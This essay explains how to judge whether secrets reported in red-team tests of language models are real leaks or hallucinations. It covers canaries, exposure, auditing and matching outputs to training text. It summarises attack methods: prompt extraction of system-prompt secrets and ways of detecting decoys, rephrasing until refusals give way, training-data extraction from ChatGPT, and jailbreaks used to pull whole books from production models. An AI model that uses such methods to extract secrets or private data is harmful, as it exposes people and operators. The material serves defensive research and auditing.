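# Telling hallucinated secrets from real data leaks in red-team reports on language models

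## Where an apparent secret can come from

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone hostile does. Red teams that work on language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) write prompts meant to draw out output the developer wanted the model to withhold. Some of their findings are leaks, such as a password, a stranger's phone number, or an application's hidden instructions.

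Suppose a tester asks a company's support chatbot to list any access keys it has stored. An access key is a long string that one program presents to another in place of a password. The chatbot replies with a string that has the right length and starts with the prefix that a large cloud provider puts on its keys, and the remaining characters look random. The tester reports it as a critical finding.

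When a chatbot's reply contains what looks like a secret key, a developer may have pasted a working key into the chatbot's configuration, in which case the company should revoke it today. But it is also quite possible that no such key has ever existed, and the reply alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

### Why a model produces keys that do not exist

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software around it picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole string is the product of the steps:

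P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × … × P(xₙ given everything before it)

Public code and documentation contain many keys, file paths and phone numbers, so a model learns during training what these look like. Once the prefix of a key appears in the text, the most likely continuation is more characters of a key, and the model keeps adding them until the string is about as long as keys usually are. The model does not look anything up during this process. It reproduces a key from its training data in the same way as it makes one up, except that training has made one particular continuation unusually likely.

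*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers mostly at OpenAI, addresses why a model so often invents a key when it could decline to give one. It traces hallucination (output that a model invents and that looks like fact or data) to the statistics of training. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, and presumably passwords don't either. OpenAI's plain-language companion, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares this to training an algorithm on labeled photos of pets. With enough photos it can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of them will teach it to work out a pet's birthday.

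Kalai and colleagues put a number on this through what they call the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model fresh from that training should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the fraction of a sample that had turned up only once. Facts seen once are thus a gauge of how many facts the model has not seen at all and must guess. (The theorem gives a rate. It does not say which facts the model gets wrong, and a model may well have memorized some particular string that it saw once.) In full, with probability of at least 99%,

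error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training data. For birthdays E is 364, so the first correction is about half a percentage point. With a billion training examples the next one is about the same size.

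This theorem fits secrets better than birthdays because it assumes that each correct answer is drawn at random, independently of the others, as a properly generated key is. The number of wrong keys is also so large that 2/E is close to zero, and a blind guess has almost no chance of being right. Email addresses fit the theorem less well because many of them are based on a person's name.

The bound covers only the first stage of training, and a model can always avoid an error by answering "I don't know", but models often guess instead. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave dates in July, June and January; the true date is in autumn. They argue that most benchmarks give no credit for declining, so developers end up selecting models that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*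 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a version for *Nature*, develops this explanation further. OpenAI's companion piece compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini declined 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Scoring on accuracy alone therefore ranks o4-mini slightly higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

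Red teaming plausibly makes a model more likely to invent secrets. Testers design many of their prompts to get past refusals, but when the model has no key, the correct answer is a refusal or "I don't know". In that case, a tester who rephrases the request until a key appears is selecting for an invented one.

### Five possible origins

A deployed chatbot sends the model much more than the user's message. Everything the model receives with a request is its context, which includes the system prompt (instructions that a developer places before the user's first message, usually hidden from the user), the conversation so far, and often stored notes about the account, retrieved files and tool results. A candidate, meaning a string reported as leaked but not yet checked, could therefore have come from several places. Five are worth distinguishing, because different evidence establishes each one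 and different people hold that evidence.

The model may have invented the string. This is hard to prove directly because it requires showing that no original exists. The issuer of a key can search its record of issued keys, the operator of the chatbot can search the context of that request, and the model's developer can search the training data, but an outsider can usually do none of these. Outsiders tend to point to the string's correct format instead, which is weak evidence that it is real. For example, *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks among cooperating AI agents, fills its tests with fake social security numbers that have valid area numbers and fake card numbers that pass the Luhn checksum, an arithmetic rule that ties the last digit of a card number to the others. One random number in ten passes it anyway. The model's own account of where a string came from is also weak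 evidence, because the model generates that account by the same process. In a test of the application AI Fiesta, described in Arjun's *When AI memory, simulation and provenance collide* (2026), one reply attributed its contents to named files that a later reply said did not exist.

Invented secrets are much easier to recognize when the tester put the sensitive data in the system. *ACEA* (2026), a platform that sets attacking and defending programs against each other, gives its target chatbot a fixed list of made-up records. Output counts as a genuine leak if it reproduces a record on the list, and as a hallucination if it only looks like sensitive data. This works well for the planted records but less well for other data, because a real phone number from the model's training data wouldn't match anything on the list either.

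A model can also output a real string that it never held, by guessing it. Given a name and an employer, a work email address is often easy to predict. Passwords that a model invents can be predictable too. For *Vibe Password Generation*, the security firm Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations and got only 30 different ones, one of which appeared 18 times. Strength calculators rated a password from the same model at around 100 bits, which would mean some 2¹⁰⁰ guesses to find it, yet anyone who tried the most common password first would have been right 36% of the time. Irregular also found coding agents writing passwords they had invented into database configurations. A model could therefore output a password that opens a stranger's database without a leak, because the same tendency produced it once for the database and again in the test. To establish that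 a model guessed, testers can run the same procedure where a leak is impossible, for example on people whose details the model cannot have seen, and count how often it still succeeds. They can do a fair amount of this by themselves.

Showing that a secret is memorized training data requires more evidence. Someone has to find the original in the training data, show that the context did not contain it, and show that the model is unlikely to have guessed it. Developers seldom publish their training data, so researchers like to work with models whose training data is public. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, used three open models trained on The Pile, a public collection of text that includes emails from the energy company Enron. They listed 168,202 email addresses and 23,878 phone numbers from the Enron emails. They counted an item as leaked only if the output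 matched it exactly and the item appeared nowhere in the model's input at that turn.

That last condition, which excludes addresses already in the input, removed 29–53% of the raw matches in the main experiment. An audit that only compared outputs with the list would have attributed all of those to memorization. One of the attacks opens with twelve words from the header of a real email, which contain nearly four listed addresses on average. The condition rules out copying from the input, but not guessing. The model could still have guessed an address made of a first name, a dot and a surname, even if that address is on the list.

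Anyone who has the original text can easily check whether an apparent secret came from the model's context. The developer has the system prompt, the user has their own side of the conversation, and the operator can have a record of which files the application retrieved. In *Transcription model gpt-4o-mini-transcribe prompt leakage*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes a speech-to-text model that would output the last sentence of the developer's prompt although nobody had spoken it. The developer recognized the sentence because they had written it, but a stranger who saw the same output could not have told where it came from. Some matches with the context are not leaks, since a user who gets back what they typed has learned nothing.

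The last possible source is another user's session, which an ordinary software fault can expose without the model being involved. *chatgpt bug leaked users conversation histories*, a forum discussion of a 2023 ChatGPT fault, concerns redis-py, a library that applications use to fetch temporarily stored data. It suggests, among other precautions, checking that each stored result belongs to the user requesting it. The operator holds the decisive evidence in such cases. As hCaptcha's *Research* (2026) points out, a vendor that stores prompts, or even hashes of them (short fingerprints computed from the text), can look up whether any user sent a given long and distinctive passage. Outsiders cannot do this, so hCaptcha could not settle a dispute over Google's Gemini alone, nor could Uzonyi (2026) settle the dispute over ChatGPT described in *URGENT*.

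### Real, from this system, and secret

An apparent secret is a genuine leak only if the string is real, it came from this system (meaning the model or its application held it), and it was secret. Reports of leaks often treat these three conditions as one, but a string can easily meet some of them and not others.

An invented phone number with a real area code may well belong to someone, even though the system never held it. A system can also hold a secret that isn't real. For example, its prompt might contain a placeholder key that a developer typed in as an example and never replaced. A tester who extracts the key has usefully shown that the system prompt can leak, but the key doesn't give access to anything. The issuer is the right party to confirm whether a key is real, because a tester who tries it may be logging in to something they have no permission to access.

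Reports most easily skip the question of whether the extracted text is secret. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to consider the system prompt a secret or rely on it as a security control, and to keep credentials out of it. On that view, an authentic extracted system prompt may be a minor finding unless it contains credentials such as a password.

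Whether a string is secret can also change after it is published. For years, developers left Google access keys in the visible code of web pages, for uses such as embedded maps, because nobody considered them sensitive. Windows Report's *Hackers Could Exploit Exposed Google API Keys to Access Gemini AI*, citing research by the firm Truffle Security, reports that after Google launched Gemini, the same keys also worked for Gemini in projects where a developer had switched it on. Truffle Security has since described Google's remedy, under which enabling another service no longer turns a key made for maps into a Gemini credential. A model that output one of those keys could have been repeating public text or revealing a working credential, depending on the date.

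### How much an accepted candidate is worth

Suppose a security team has 1,000 candidate leaks, of which 20 are genuine. Its check accepts 90% of the genuine leaks and 5% of the rest, so its false-positive rate is 5%. The check therefore accepts 18 of the 20 genuine leaks and 49 of the other 980 candidates, for a total of 67. Its precision, the share of accepted candidates that are genuine, is 18 out of 67, or about 27%.

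People tend to find this result too low, because a 5% false-positive rate sounds strict. The trouble is that the 5% applies to a very large group and the 90% to a very small one. If g is the share of candidates that are genuine, s the share of genuine ones the check accepts, and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = g·s / (g·s + (1 − g)·f)

If 200 of the 1,000 candidates were genuine leaks instead of 20, the same check would accept 180 genuine candidates and 40 false ones, for a precision of 82%. Readers can therefore infer little from a reported precision about how the same check would perform elsewhere unless they also know how common genuine leaks were among the candidates. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. In the original example, the check classifies 949 of the 1,000 candidates correctly, but rejecting every candidate would classify 980 correctly.

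The team could cut the false-positive rate to 0.5%, which would leave about 5 false acceptances and a precision of 78%. Or it could put the 67 accepted candidates through a second check of the same quality. Only if the two checks make mistakes independently would this leave about 16 genuine candidates and 2 or 3 false ones, a precision of around 87%. A test of a key's format and a reviewer's impression that the key looks authentic are not independent, since an invented key with the right prefix and length will tend to pass both.

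## Planted secrets that can be recognized

A model can learn what keys look like, but it can't learn a random string it never saw. Testers can therefore check for leaks by generating a random string, called a canary, putting it somewhere a leak could reach, and seeing whether the model later outputs it. ACEA's list of made-up records is a set of canaries.

The tester first chooses a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and fills in the digits with a random number generator. A language model is a poor source for the digits because its choices can repeat, as Irregular found when it got repeated passwords from Claude. Next the tester plants the string in the training data, or in the context of a deployed application, and records where and how many times it was planted. If the string is in the training data, the tester trains the model exactly as the developer would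 train the real one. The tester then searches the model's output for the string. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can also check whether the model favors the planted string over others that the generator was equally likely to produce.

A full match can hardly be an invention, but how strong the evidence is depends on how many strings the generator could have produced:

| Planted secret | Possible values | Bits (log₂) | Chance that a million different blind guesses include it |
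|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit code | 10,000 | 13.3 | certain |
| Nine-digit number | 1 billion | 29.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Six letters and digits, case-sensitive | 57 billion | 35.7 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 32 hexadecimal digits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 | 1 in 3.4 × 10³² |

A planted four-digit code that appears in the output is weak evidence of a leak. A model that writes many four-digit numbers will eventually produce the code by chance, and sooner if it looks like a year. If the planted secret is 32 random hexadecimal digits, a chance match is practically impossible, so the model or its application must have had access to the string. The odds of a chance match have to be calculated separately when near matches count. If a tester allows one wrong digit in a nine-digit number, 82 different numbers qualify, so a chance match is 82 times as likely.

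### Exposure

A model can memorize a canary and still never output it during a test. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure that picks up such cases. The tester computes the probability that the model gives to every string the generator could have produced, sorts them from most to least probable, and notes the canary's rank. Then

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

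A nine-digit number has 10⁹ possible values, and log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9, so a canary at rank 1 has an exposure of 29.9 bits. At rank 1,000 its exposure is 29.9 − 10.0, or about 19.9 bits, and someone guessing in the model's order would reach it on the thousandth try. Blind guessing would take half a billion tries on average.

In the paper's example, the canary was 281265017, and the model rated it the most probable of the billion candidates. The runner-up differed by one digit and was about a fifteenth as probable. But the most probable first digit after "The random number is" was 0, so software that always picked the most likely next character would have missed the canary. A model may therefore have memorized a canary even if a red team's prompts never produce it.

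Exposure can also be read as a false-positive rate. If the model was not trained on the canary, every rank is equally likely, even if the model favors some digits, because a random generator chose the string. For a single canary, the chance of an exposure of at least e bits is then 2⁻ᵉ, or about one in a thousand for 10 bits. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) planted ten canaries with six-digit numbers and reported the highest exposure among the ten. On that measure, a model that had memorized none of them would still show nearly 4 bits or more half the time.

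The highest possible exposure for a six-digit canary is 19.93 bits, which it reaches when it ranks first among all possible strings. A nine-digit canary has the same exposure at rank 1,000, with 999 strings above it. An exposure therefore means little without the number of possible secrets.

### The first experiments

The models in *The Secret Sharer* were tiny by current standards, and most of its results are now of historical interest. One model had about 600,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and was trained on 5 megabytes of financial news. Carlini and colleagues had added one sentence containing a social security number to that text. Given the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number. An English–Vietnamese translation model fully memorized its canary, or planted secret, after four insertions.

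Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, did much better. It trained on billions of word sequences from the emails of millions of users. Carlini and colleagues planted phrases of random words in that data, some of them 10,000 times, and exposure reached only about 10 bits, far too low to extract the phrases. The amount of other data seems to matter a great deal, since a canary that makes up a noticeable part of a small dataset is a tiny fraction of a large one.

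They also tested whether exposure predicts extraction. With about 2³⁰ possible secrets, a search that followed the model's most probable paths always recovered the canary at exposures above 33 and never below 31. (Values above 30 are possible because they estimated high exposures by fitting a curve, without counting every candidate.)

Since canaries are artificial, *The Secret Sharer* also tested ten real social security and credit card numbers in the Enron emails, training a separate model on each sender's messages. It extracted three. One card number was not extracted despite an exposure of 36. The maximum exposure for a sixteen-digit number is about 53 bits, so more than 100,000 other numbers still ranked above it.

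The only defense that removed the effect was differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single record, usually by adding noise. It lowered the exposure of one canary from 31 bits to between 1 and 3, with some loss of accuracy.

### Holding back half the canaries

Developers of large models adopted the method, and some of their reports concluded that their models memorized little, yet other researchers kept extracting training text from production models. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute the discrepancy to the choice of canaries. Developers had planted random tokens, which are not necessarily what a model memorizes most easily, whereas people extracting data find whatever is easiest to extract.

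Their best canaries mostly used a secret token that appeared nowhere else in the training data. They counted a canary as detected if the model's loss on it (a measure of how improbable a text is under the model) fell below a threshold, which they set so that only 1% of canaries left out of training were wrongly accepted. On the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, this test detected 49.6% of the planted canaries, compared with 4.2% for an earlier canary design. A developer who had tested only the earlier design could easily have concluded that the model had memorized very little.

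For a formal privacy audit, Panda and colleagues generated 1,000 canaries, planted a random half in the training data and then guessed which ones had been planted. This is a form of membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data. Because the held-back canaries came from the same generator, the researchers could measure the audit's false-positive rate, which is almost never measured in reports of real-world leaks.

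The audit covered models trained with differential privacy at ε = 4. Apart from a tiny failure probability, this setting guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e⁴, or about 55. The audit showed an ε of at least about 1, a factor of 2.7. If the developer implemented the training correctly, the true ε is between 1 and 4. With 100 guesses, even a perfect score would have demonstrated an ε of only 2.99 at 99% confidence, so this audit couldn't have confirmed an ε of 4.

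Sometimes an auditor has only text that the model wrote and can't see its probabilities, for instance when a company releases synthetic records in place of real ones. A bizarre string is then a risky canary because the model may rarely write anything like it. Some canaries in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) have moderately surprising endings, within a range that performed well in earlier work on synthetic text.

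### Traps and watermarks in published text

Writers and publishers can plant text in a developer's training set only indirectly, by putting it in what they publish. Mapmakers used to add a fake street to their maps so that its appearance on a rival's map would be evidence of copying. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested a similar method in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They hid made-up passages in thousands of public-domain books, and their partners trained the model from scratch on data that included those books.

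The traps were surprisingly hard to detect. Meeus and colleagues report AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly picked planted passage gets a more suspicious score than a similar unplanted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A passage of 50 tokens repeated 100 times in a book scored 0.521. Even 1,000 repetitions of a 25-token passage gave only 0.557. The best result was 0.748, for 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times, which is clearly better than chance but would be weak evidence in a dispute over a single book. Few authors would accept a thousand nonsense passages in a book, although Meeus and colleagues suggest that a website could hide them from human readers while leaving them visible to the programs that collect training data.

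Another drawback of repetition is that many developers delete duplicate text before training. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes fuzzy traps to get around this, but concedes that a developer who tried to remove traps could probably succeed.

Data watermarks allow a cleaner statistical test. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) have the publisher draw a mark at random and add it to many documents before release. The marks that weren't drawn serve as the comparison group, much as in exposure. If the model gives the real mark a higher probability than all but 1% of the alternatives, the chance of a false detection is 1%. They also treated cryptographic hashes already in the training data of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, as natural marks, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times. A password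 that appeared on one web page would be far below that threshold, but the threshold is for detection by this one test, and a model may have memorized rarer strings.

Wei and colleagues mark text with random characters or lookalike letters. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, make small edits so that randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often, then look for those pairs in the model's output. This worked in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset) even when the marked text made up less than 5% of the tokens. Such a mark can show that a model trained on a dataset, but not that any particular secret in the dataset leaked.

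### The BIG-bench canary

The best-known canary is a public string in BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks for language models. The BIG-bench files carry this fixed hexadecimal string so that developers can find them and leave them out of training. If a model can complete the string from memory, text containing it was still in the training data.

A blog post, *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), reports that GPT-4-base and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reproduce the canary string. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports the same of Gemini 3 Pro, and a follow-up by the same writer, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, adds Claude Opus 4.5. The string is too long for any of these models to have guessed. A chatbot with web search can look it up, so the test only works with search switched off.

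The matches are less clear evidence of what the models were trained on. The post on Gemini 3 infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. But people have also put the string in blog posts and other benchmarks, and a model could have learned it from any of these. In the discussion of the follow-up, a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini says that Google removes text containing benchmark questions whether or not the canary is present. If so, Gemini could reproduce the string even if it was trained on few of the questions. The evidence that GPT-4-base was trained on benchmark data is stronger because that model also reproduced large parts of the code for several of the 19 tasks tested.

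### Canaries in the context

Planting a canary in a system prompt is much easier, since it needs no training and the tester can change the string at will. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a large public contest of this kind, held at SaTML, a conference on machine learning security. Teams first built defenses around GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, each guarding a random six-character secret in the system prompt. Other teams then tried to extract the secrets.

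The organizers counted an extraction only if the attacking team submitted the correct string to a separate checking service, which allowed ten guesses per defense. A correct guess earned 1,050 points minus 50 for every chat the team had opened with that defense. The organizers then added a bonus for speed and reduced the score for each team that had broken the same defense. Ten wrong guesses earned nothing. There were 57 billion possible secrets, so ten blind guesses had about a 1 in 5.7 billion chance of including the right one, and a correct submission was almost certainly a genuine extraction.

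Attackers broke all 44 accepted defenses at least once. Of 137,063 chats, 5,461 (4%) led to a correct guess. This count is slightly inaccurate because a team could extract a secret one character per chat, and only the last of those chats counted as a success.

All three winning defenses put false secrets in the system prompt. These decoys had the right length, were really in the prompt, and came back unchanged however the attacker asked. One attacking team learned to treat this consistency as a sign of a decoy and kept going until it found the real secret. Without the checking service, attackers would presumably have reported many of these decoys as successful extractions. Debenedetti and colleagues note that some attackers also found a way to check strings without using up guesses, because a defense's output filter could react differently to the real secret.

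Canaries can test other parts of the context. *ContextLeak* (2025) audits systems that show a model private examples of a task. It plants a canary among the examples and asks the model for one answer if the canary is present and another if it isn't, so the auditor only needs to see the output.

*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes a way to test whether a service trains on documents its users upload. The auditor opens accounts, uploads documents containing a marker, asks questions that make the service retrieve them, and rates the replies with a deliberate bias. If the service trains on those ratings, it should pick up the bias, which the auditor can then look for.

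### Why canary results don't transfer easily

*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found that small choices in planting a canary can reverse the result. The researchers fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions and added a made-up name and four-digit code to some of the examples. The model always had to produce the code in its answer. In one version the question also included the code, and in the other it had a blank instead. At test time they hid the code in both.

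When the code had been visible in the question during training, median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances. When the code had been blanked out, median exposure reached the ceiling of 13.3 bits by 16 appearances. One four-digit canary could reach the ceiling by luck, but at least half of 64 canaries could not. The models trained with the code visible had learned to copy it, and when given a question with a different code, they output the new code every time. An audit that left the canary in its test prompt would therefore have reported leaks from a model that remembered almost nothing. Khaderi and colleagues excluded strings already in the model's input for the same reason.

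Exposure also depended on when the canaries appeared in training. For canaries that appeared eight times, moving the appearances from the first fifth of training to the last raised median exposure from 3.7 bits to 13.3. When the training schedule made smaller and smaller adjustments to the model toward the end, the same move lowered median exposure from 8.8 bits to 1.3.

Canaries also affect one another. Those that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when all the others also appeared four times, but they reached the ceiling when some of the others appeared more often. A different problem is that canaries planted together can interfere with one another and weaken the audit, so *Detectability without Interference* (2026) selects canaries that interfere less.

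An audit that finds low exposure therefore offers little reassurance about other data in the same training set. Carlini and colleagues advised planting very odd strings to approximate the worst case and ordinary-looking ones to get closer to the average case. Randomly generated passwords probably resemble canaries fairly closely, but facts about a person's life resemble them much less. Schwarzschild and colleagues state that their results don't directly calibrate the risk for real private records.

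A canary audit can suggest how prone a system is to leaking, and so how common genuine leaks may be among the reported strings, but it can't show which of them are genuine. Computing the exposure of a reported key, by ranking it against random keys of the same format, can't show this either. The key is under suspicion because the model output it, and models tend to output strings to which they give a high probability, so an invented key could also rank near the top. The calculation is only valid for a string that somebody chose without looking at the model's output.

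Secrets that were already in the training data can meet that condition. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi et al., 2025) uses SSH keys (keys for logging in to remote computers), hashes and shortened web addresses from the training data, and compares them with newly generated strings in the same formats. Nobody has to plant anything or retrain the model, but the auditor needs to know which strings were in the training data.

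## Matching outputs to known training text

Most text extracted from models wasn't deliberately planted in the training data, so anyone who wants to confirm it has to look for the original. If a long passage of output also appears word for word in a document older than the model, the model almost certainly didn't invent it. Researchers without access to the training data usually search a substitute, such as the web.

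### GPT-2 and web searches

The best-known early study, now mostly of historical interest, is *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020). They worked with GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of public web pages without releasing the collection. They generated three batches of 200,000 passages, each 256 tokens long. In the first batch, the model generated text without a prompt. In the second, the software picked the opening tokens more randomly for variety. In the third, the model continued a few tokens taken from web pages.

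They then ranked each batch in six ways, hoping to bring memorized text to the top. The simplest ranking used perplexity, which is low when the model gives each token a high probability:

perplexity = P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)^(−1/n)

If GPT-2 gives every token in a passage a probability of one half, the passage's perplexity is 2. Memorized text has low perplexity, but so does a sentence repeated over and over. Four of the other rankings therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measurement of the same passage: its perplexity under one of two smaller versions of GPT-2, its size after compression by the program zlib, or its perplexity after conversion to lower case. The zlib ranking moved repeated sentences down the list because they compress well, and moved up random identifiers that GPT-2 predicts easily but zlib can't compress. The sixth ranking ordered passages by their most predictable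 stretch of 50 tokens.

Combining three batches with six rankings gave 18 lists. Carlini and colleagues took 100 passages from near the top of each, for a total of 1,800 candidates. One of four authors searched the web for each candidate and accepted it if a non-trivial part exactly matched a page. The team also sent all 1,800 to OpenAI, which checked whether a passage's three-word sequences occurred close together in the training data. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this looser test can produce false positives. The table shows how many of each 100 candidates they confirmed.

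| Ranking | Started from nothing | More random opening | Started from web text | Total of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 | 51 (17%) |
| Compared with small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 | 141 (47%) |
| Compared with medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 | 116 (39%) |
| Compared with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 | 172 (57%) |
| Compared with lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 | 135 (45%) |
| Best 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 | 119 (40%) |

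The totals add up to 734, but only 604 of the confirmed passages were distinct because different rankings often picked the same passage. The paper's overall rate of 33.5% is 604 out of 1,800.

Ranking by perplexity alone worked badly, presumably because GPT-2 also gave high probability to text it had invented. The confirmation rates measure how well each ranking worked, not how much GPT-2 had memorized. Carlini (2025) explains in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* that the count of confirmed samples stopped at about 600 because people had to check every candidate by hand and only got through 1,800.

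GPT-2 produced several web addresses that led to live pages, but the researchers couldn't find where the model got them and left them out of the count. In another case, a generated news story about a real murder named a victim of an unrelated shooting as the killer. The accusation was false, although parts of the story were memorized from different sources. A match is evidence only for the words that match, so a red team that confirms a name and an address separately hasn't confirmed that they belong together.

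### An index in place of the training data

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues automated the search in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) by using a suffix array, which lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find a passage, a program checks the middle entry, discards the half of the list that can't contain the passage, and repeats. With a trillion positions, this takes only about 40 steps.

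"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" first tested open models whose training data is public. An output counted as extracted if it contained at least 50 consecutive tokens (roughly 38 words) that appeared verbatim in the training data. To choose that length, the researchers compared the largest dataset with news articles written after it was compiled. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled this to be safe. They also excluded monotonous text, such as long runs of spaces or numbers. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the tokens these models generated were part of a matching passage.

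OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so Nasr and colleagues built a substitute by merging four large public collections into a 9-terabyte index. A match in this index shows that the text already existed, though not which copy of it OpenAI used. A match over 50 tokens of varied text is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

With a simple attack, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output tokens belonged to passages that matched known training text, which made the model look unusually safe. A new attack raised the rate about 150-fold and yielded more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200 in fees. In the strongest configuration, over 5% of the output was copied verbatim, according to the researchers' blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, the version presented at a 2025 conference, describes two attacks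 and reports thousands of training examples from several proprietary models.

Nasr and colleagues also searched Google by hand for 494 outputs. They found 150 of them on the web, compared with 70 in the index. Part of the difference arises because the hand check accepted nearly verbatim copies. The rest is presumably due to pages missing from the index. However, a page found by a web search may be newer than the model.

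The hand check casts doubt on the researchers' estimate that doubling the size of their index would reveal only about 20% more memorized text. They based that estimate on tests with smaller versions of the index, and concluded that the full index was nearly large enough. The estimate assumed that any added text would resemble what the index already held. That assumption was probably wrong, because the hand check more than doubled the count.

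### How much of the personal data was real

Nasr and colleagues searched 15,000 of ChatGPT's outputs for apparent personal data, such as phone numbers and addresses, using text patterns and a second language model. They then looked up each find in the index. They found matches in the index for 16.9% of the 15,000 outputs, or roughly 2,530. These were 85.8% of the outputs with apparent personal data, so about 2,950 outputs contained such data in total.

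This is one of the few published figures for how often apparent leaks are real, and it could be too high or too low. Some of the remaining 420 or so were probably real too, given how much the index missed. But a phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens and can match by chance. If an index contained 500 million different ten-digit numbers, one in 20 random ten-digit numbers would match. Finding a number also doesn't show whose it is, which is why some researchers test names and contact details together.

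I am even more careful about applying the 85.8% to other red-team reports, because this attack made ChatGPT output raw web text, which is full of real contact details. A tester who asks a chatbot for a particular person's phone number may well get an invented number much more often.

### How close a match has to be

Most extraction studies require an exact match. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, in which the researcher gives the model 50 tokens of a training document and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. A single changed comma fails the test. Looser standards can accept text that the model merely guessed, and reported rates depend heavily on the standard. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that up to 15% of what popular chatbots wrote in response to ordinary requests,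 such as for a letter or a tutorial, overlapped with existing text. That figure can't be compared with the 0.02% for ChatGPT, because they deliberately counted overlaps that fall between common short phrases and long verbatim copies.

Counting correct words is particularly misleading. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested models that can fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. With randomly placed blanks, one model restored 56% of the missing tokens, mostly by inferring them from the visible words, but reproduced only 0.37% of the snippets exactly.

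Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, allow small differences in a more controlled way. They look up outputs with infini-gram, a search engine for exact word sequences in public training datasets. When it finds a match, they extend the match in both directions and accept it if it reaches 50 tokens with only a few mismatches. They also reject text as repetitive if the number of different tokens divided by the total is below 0.1, as in a 50-token passage with only four different tokens. Counting only exact matches, up to 22.2% of 500 replies from the open model Llama 2 70B contained memorized text. This is a share of replies, so a long reply counts in full even if only 50 of its tokens match, whereas Nasr and colleagues reported shares of tokens.

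### Whole books

Exact matching is impractical for a whole book because a model may reproduce thousands of words with an occasional slip. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, devised a near-verbatim test. Their program finds passages that appear in the same order in the output and the book. It joins neighboring passages separated by at most 2 words and discards any under 20 words. It then joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to 10 words and discards any under 100. The words in the gaps don't count. The near-verbatim recall is the share of the book that remains.

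In August and September 2025 they tested four models that were then on the market and have since been superseded. Two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, first needed a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets past a model's refusals. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
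| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Each figure comes from a single run, with different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but its 4% is still about 3,200 words. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

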